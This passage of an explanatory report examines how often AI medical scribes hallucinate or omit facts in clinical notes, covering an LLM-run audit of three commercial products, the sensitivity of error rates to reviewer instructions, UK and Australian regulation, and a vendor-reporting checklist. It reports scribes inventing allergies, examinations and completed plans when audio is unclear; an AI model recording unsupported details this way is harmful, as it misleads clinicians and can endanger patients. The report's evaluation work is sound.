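Asgari and colleagues compared their best results with an earlier study, which found that clinicians' notes averaged one error and four omissions. They cited only the major errors from their own notes. With minor omissions included, their notes averaged 3.4 omissions in experiment 8 and 2.2 in experiment 11. Both figures are below four, but different reviewers judged the clinicians' notes. They also compared successive prompts on the same transcripts, so the best prompts may do worse on new ones.

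### Errors per summary

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) covers 100 randomly chosen adult visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained a hallucination and 47% left out clinically relevant information. Only 33% had no errors of any kind, compared with 10% of GPT-3.5's.

Most of the difference between 42% and 1.47% comes from the unit of measurement, because Kornblith's figure is the share of summaries with at least one hallucination and Asgari and colleagues' figure is the share of sentences. The notes in the Asgari study averaged 29 sentences. If hallucinations were independent, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would put at least one in about 35% of notes. If no note had more than one, the share would be 42%, the same as Kornblith's figure for emergency department summaries.

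The comparison of omissions changes even more. Asgari and colleagues' 3.45% is far lower than Kornblith's 47%, but it amounts to 3.8 omissions per note, so most of their notes probably had at least one. The emergency summaries did better on the share of documents with at least one omission.

Studies also differ in what they count as a hallucination. Kornblith counts hallucinations separately from inaccuracies, which appeared in 10% of GPT-4's summaries. Asgari and colleagues count a statement that reverses what the patient said as a hallucination.

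Most of the emergency errors were not dangerous. They averaged 0.57 on a harm scale that goes up to 7, and only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm is possible. But an average can't show whether a system is safe, because many trivial errors will keep it low even when a few errors are serious.

### An audit of three commercial scribes

The two studies above tested general-purpose models from 2023. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues, who also built the omission benchmark described earlier, audited three commercial scribes in August 2026. They used 142 consultations: 57 recorded UK consultations with actors as patients, 45 simulated US appointments, and 40 scenarios they wrote. One product wrote two versions of each note, bringing the total to 565 notes.

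The audit worked as follows:

1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, looking for a particular type of error in 11 of the passes and for anything else in the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The researchers kept the 5,898 that it had rated as medium or high importance.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every remaining candidate. Their instructions were to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to do so.
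4. When the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

This left 618 verified findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Because several passes could find the same error, there were fewer distinct errors, about 265 by one way of grouping the findings. The table shows the five largest groups and a smaller one that matters for treatment.

| Failure | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | A painkiller recorded at half the prescribed dose |
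| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient named "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | Advice for gastroenteritis, but no mention of the diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" turned into a specific date |
| Invented examinations | 42 | 10 | Physical findings from a telephone call |
| Plans recorded as done | 32 | 11 | An ECG recorded as performed before anyone had arranged it |

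The notes both invented allergies and missed real ones. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. If the patient was having a heart attack, this error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin when it was needed. One group of errors didn't fit any of the published categories. For example, a doctor suggested a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but two of the products recorded the thumb splint as applied. The thumb splint was mentioned in the transcript, so a verifier that only looked for matching text could have accepted the claim.

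The products had no access to patient records, which would normally supply a name and sex. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%. In clinical use, the products would still encounter other gaps in the audio, and the audit suggests that they often fill these with invented details.

The three products had failures in 21%, 40% and 42% of their notes, but comparing these rates isn't fair because the product with the lowest rate received written transcripts, while the other two received audio recordings.

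### How the reviewer's instructions change the rate

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their result depended on the instructions. They had Claude Opus 5 re-review 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes. The new instructions told it to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable. The model, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

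| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction from strict to lenient raised the share of candidate errors that were verified from 9.3% to 79.0%. The lenient review kept every error that the strict panel kept and added 889 more. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Depending on the instruction and the reviewer, a vendor could report that 28%, 55% or 97% of the same notes contain an error.

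The strict panel rejected errors that many clinicians would correct, and the lenient reviewer counted matters of style and placement, so none of these rates is the true one. For instance, the strict panel accepted 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5%.

Two clinicians also checked samples without knowing what the panel had decided. A doctor who co-wrote the paper agreed with 20 of 21 verified errors, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. The panel may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to accept any candidate they were shown. A sample with more obviously false candidates would help distinguish these explanations.

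#### Why audits disagree about omissions

Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified findings, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits. The strict instruction explains part of the difference. A reviewer can easily check whether a drug in the note appears in the transcript, but can nearly always argue that a missing fact wasn't important enough to include. The panel accepted 24.6% of candidates from the search for fabrications and only 6.1% from the search for omissions.

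Omission rates also depend on whether an audit accepts a fact recorded in a different section of the note. Of 40 rejected omissions that the researchers re-examined, the panel had rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Another audit might count such a fact as missing from the section where it belongs, so a vendor can lower its omission rate by choosing the more lenient rule, without changing any notes.

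The researchers work for Composo, so they have an interest in persuading hospitals to commission audits. They have released their prompts, findings and code, but not the products' names or notes. Others can therefore run the same audit on a product they have access to, but they can't check the results for these three products.

### When an inference counts as a hallucination

Some disagreements are about what counts as support. If a patient says he gets breathless climbing stairs, a doctor may write "dyspnoea on exertion", and few people would call this a hallucination. A diagnosis that a scribe adds but the doctor never mentioned is harder to classify.

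Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that strict checkers mistake normal medical writing for hallucination. They work for Augnito, which makes clinical documentation software. They generated notes from 100 transcripts and had a language model judge each claim under two sets of rules:

- The strict judge accepted only claims that the transcript stated explicitly.
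- The second judge also accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names, standard summary phrases and reasonable medical inferences. For each claim, it received relevant entries from medical terminologies and drug databases.

The average hallucination rate was 35.2% under the strict rules and 9.1% under the second set. Human annotators arrived at 10.4%.

The case for accepting inferences is strongest when they add no new information. In one transcript, the patient took Zestril and the note listed the same drug as lisinopril. The strict judge labeled this a hallucination. A filter using that judge would delete a correct medication, and a company trying to lower its score might produce notes that copy the patient's words and omit useful medical terms. Vachhani and colleagues also argue that writing a clinical note involves interpretation, so a good assessment has to allow it.

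A drawback of the second set of rules is that it also allows new clinical judgements. In the same transcript, the patient has burning stomach pain, and the doctor orders a test for the bacterium *H. pylori* but doesn't name a diagnosis. The note lists peptic ulcer disease as a diagnosis and suggests a referral to a specialist if symptoms persist. The second judge accepts both because they are medically reasonable. But a colleague who read the note would think the doctor had made that diagnosis and considered that referral.

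Apparent translations into clinical language can contain errors too. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, which was recorded as "a 15 pack-year history". A pack-year is a year of smoking 20 cigarettes a day, so the note includes an amount he never gave. Standard phrases are also risky. The second judge accepts "alert, in no acute distress" although nobody said it. In the three-scribe audit, two products recorded examinations during telephone calls, and a judge that accepts routine findings could fail to flag some of these.

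The second judge and the humans had similar averages, but they could have flagged different claims. The experiment also changed the rules and added the medical databases at the same time, so its results don't show how much each change contributed.

A better report would count reworded statements separately from inferred ones. A scribe could then replace "Zestril" with "lisinopril" without confirmation, but mark an inferred diagnosis such as "peptic ulcer disease" for the doctor to confirm.

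### Checking notes against the patient record

Most of these assessments compare a note with the conversation. VeriFact, which Chung and colleagues described in 2026, checks generated text against the patient's health record instead. (It is unrelated to the VeriFact measure of factual recall discussed earlier.) According to *One note in three*, its best configuration agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays.

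This overall agreement is high for a verifier, but it doesn't show how many errors the verifier would catch. If 1.47% of statements were hallucinated, even a verifier that was equally accurate on supported and hallucinated statements would flag about five supported statements for every hallucination it caught.

A patient's record can confirm details that often don't come up in the conversation with the doctor, such as the patient's name, sex and existing prescriptions. But it can't confirm what the doctor decided during the current visit, and if it contains a mistake, a checker will approve any text that repeats it. A scribe's notes therefore need to be checked against both the record and the conversation. VeriFact doesn't look for omissions.

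### Studies in hospitals and clinics

Mock consultations make it possible to give several products the same input, but real appointments are longer and messier. *One note in three* summarises several studies of scribes in everyday use:

- In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026), doctors assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. This is close to the 15.4% of notes in which the three-scribe audit verified an omission. The pilot probably undercounted, because doctors may not notice that a fact is missing.
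- Lukac and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of two products, with 48,349 visits in the groups that used a scribe. They measured doctors' experience and asked about errors in a survey. Without an audit of the notes, the trial can't show how many errors the doctors missed.
- An evaluation of four products in acute care at Oxford University Hospitals (2026) found that accuracy depended on the clinical workflow more than on the product. A rate from a general practice may therefore be a poor guide to a hospital ward.

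None of these figures shows whether AI notes contain more errors than the notes they replace. Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared eleven AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases, and blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. In a study by a scribe vendor, Palm and colleagues (2025) reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes from the same visits. The 31% figure would be easy to misread without the rate for doctors' notes.

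### What regulators and health services require

British hospitals have the most detailed guidance, although much of the responsibility falls on them. The MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, decided in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026) that a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a conversation for a clinician to review. It is a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it orders tests without a clinician's approval. A scribe that only writes summaries also becomes a device if its manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis.

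The decision loosened the previous rules, under which NHS England required suppliers to have at least the lowest class of device registration to join its list of scribe products. The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that scribes already judge what is important enough to include. It warns that individual clinicians and hospitals will now bear more of the responsibility if a scribe leaves out something relevant. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, other critics point out that doctors have no training in judging the accuracy of these products.

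Even when a scribe isn't a medical device, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises hospitals to audit their notes regularly, collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer and have users approve every output. In version 2, the safety considerations "can include" asking for evidence on the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. According to *One note in three*, the current version, updated on the same day as the MHRA's decision, requires hospitals to obtain those rates.

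NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from the two bodies, tells hospital boards to ensure their contracts let them monitor performance and audit compliance, including when the supplier updates its AI model. After an update, a previously measured error rate may no longer hold, and a threshold calibrated on the old model is no longer valid.

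In Australia, the TGA (Therapeutic Goods Administration) also exempts scribes that only record and summarise, but not those that add clinical content the health professional didn't explicitly state. A scribe that regularly adds its own diagnoses or follow-up recommendations is therefore likely to be a medical device, even if Vachhani and colleagues' second judge would accept everything it wrote. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners' *TGA weighs in on AI discussions* quotes a TGA review in which users said that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments beyond the clinician's own.

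Guidance in the United States is less settled. *One note in three* reports that in August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and invited comments until October. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, found few independent studies of how accurate AI note-taking tools are.

None of the British or Australian guidance described here sets a maximum error rate. NHS England comes closest to requiring a measurement of omissions, but Fox and colleagues point out that no official standard defines how to measure them. Without such a standard, a limit would mean little. For example, if the limit were 35% of notes, the three products combined would have passed under the strict panel, with 31.3%, but failed badly under the lenient reviewer.

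### What a buyer should ask a vendor to report

Fox and colleagues suggest that buyers ask how the vendor measured its error rate, which known types of failure it has tested for, and how the product performs on the buyer's own consultations. Together with the other evidence on filters and omissions, this leads to a more specific list:

1. **Hallucinations and omissions separately.** The vendor should give the number of each per note, the share of notes with at least one, and the number of notes and sentences checked. A combined accuracy figure can hide a product that avoids invention by leaving things out.
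2. **The full review method.** This includes the instructions, who or what did the reviewing, and how often reviewers agreed. Fox and colleagues cite one vendor whose 90.2% score for capturing information counted only major or critical gaps as failures.
3. **The rules for difficult cases.** The buyer needs to know whether the vendor accepts an inferred diagnosis as supported, and whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing.
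4. **Severity.** The report should separate errors that could change treatment from minor ones and show examples of each. It should give the number of serious errors as well as the average.
5. **Results for known weak points.** These include allergies, medication, doses, examinations, diagnoses, and plans recorded as done. The vendor should also explain what the product writes when the audio is unclear or nobody answers a question.
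6. **What the filter removes.** If the product deletes or rewrites suspect statements, the vendor should report errors and omissions before and after filtering, and how many correct statements the filter removes for each error. If it flags them instead, as CARE does, the vendor should report how much text clinicians have to check and how many errors remain unflagged.
7. **Human notes from the same consultations.** The same reviewers should assess them by the same rules, without knowing who or what wrote each note.
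8. **The product version and test conditions.** The buyer should know which model the vendor tested, in which specialties and accents, and whether the product had access to the patient's record. The vendor should repeat the tests after each major update.
9. **A trial on the buyer's own consultations.** Running the three-scribe audit cost about $530 in model fees for 565 notes, although making the recordings and getting approval to share patient data would add to this. A small trial gives only a rough answer. With 115 notes, the audit's estimate of 27.8% had a confidence interval from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to separate two products whose true rates differ by ten percentage points.
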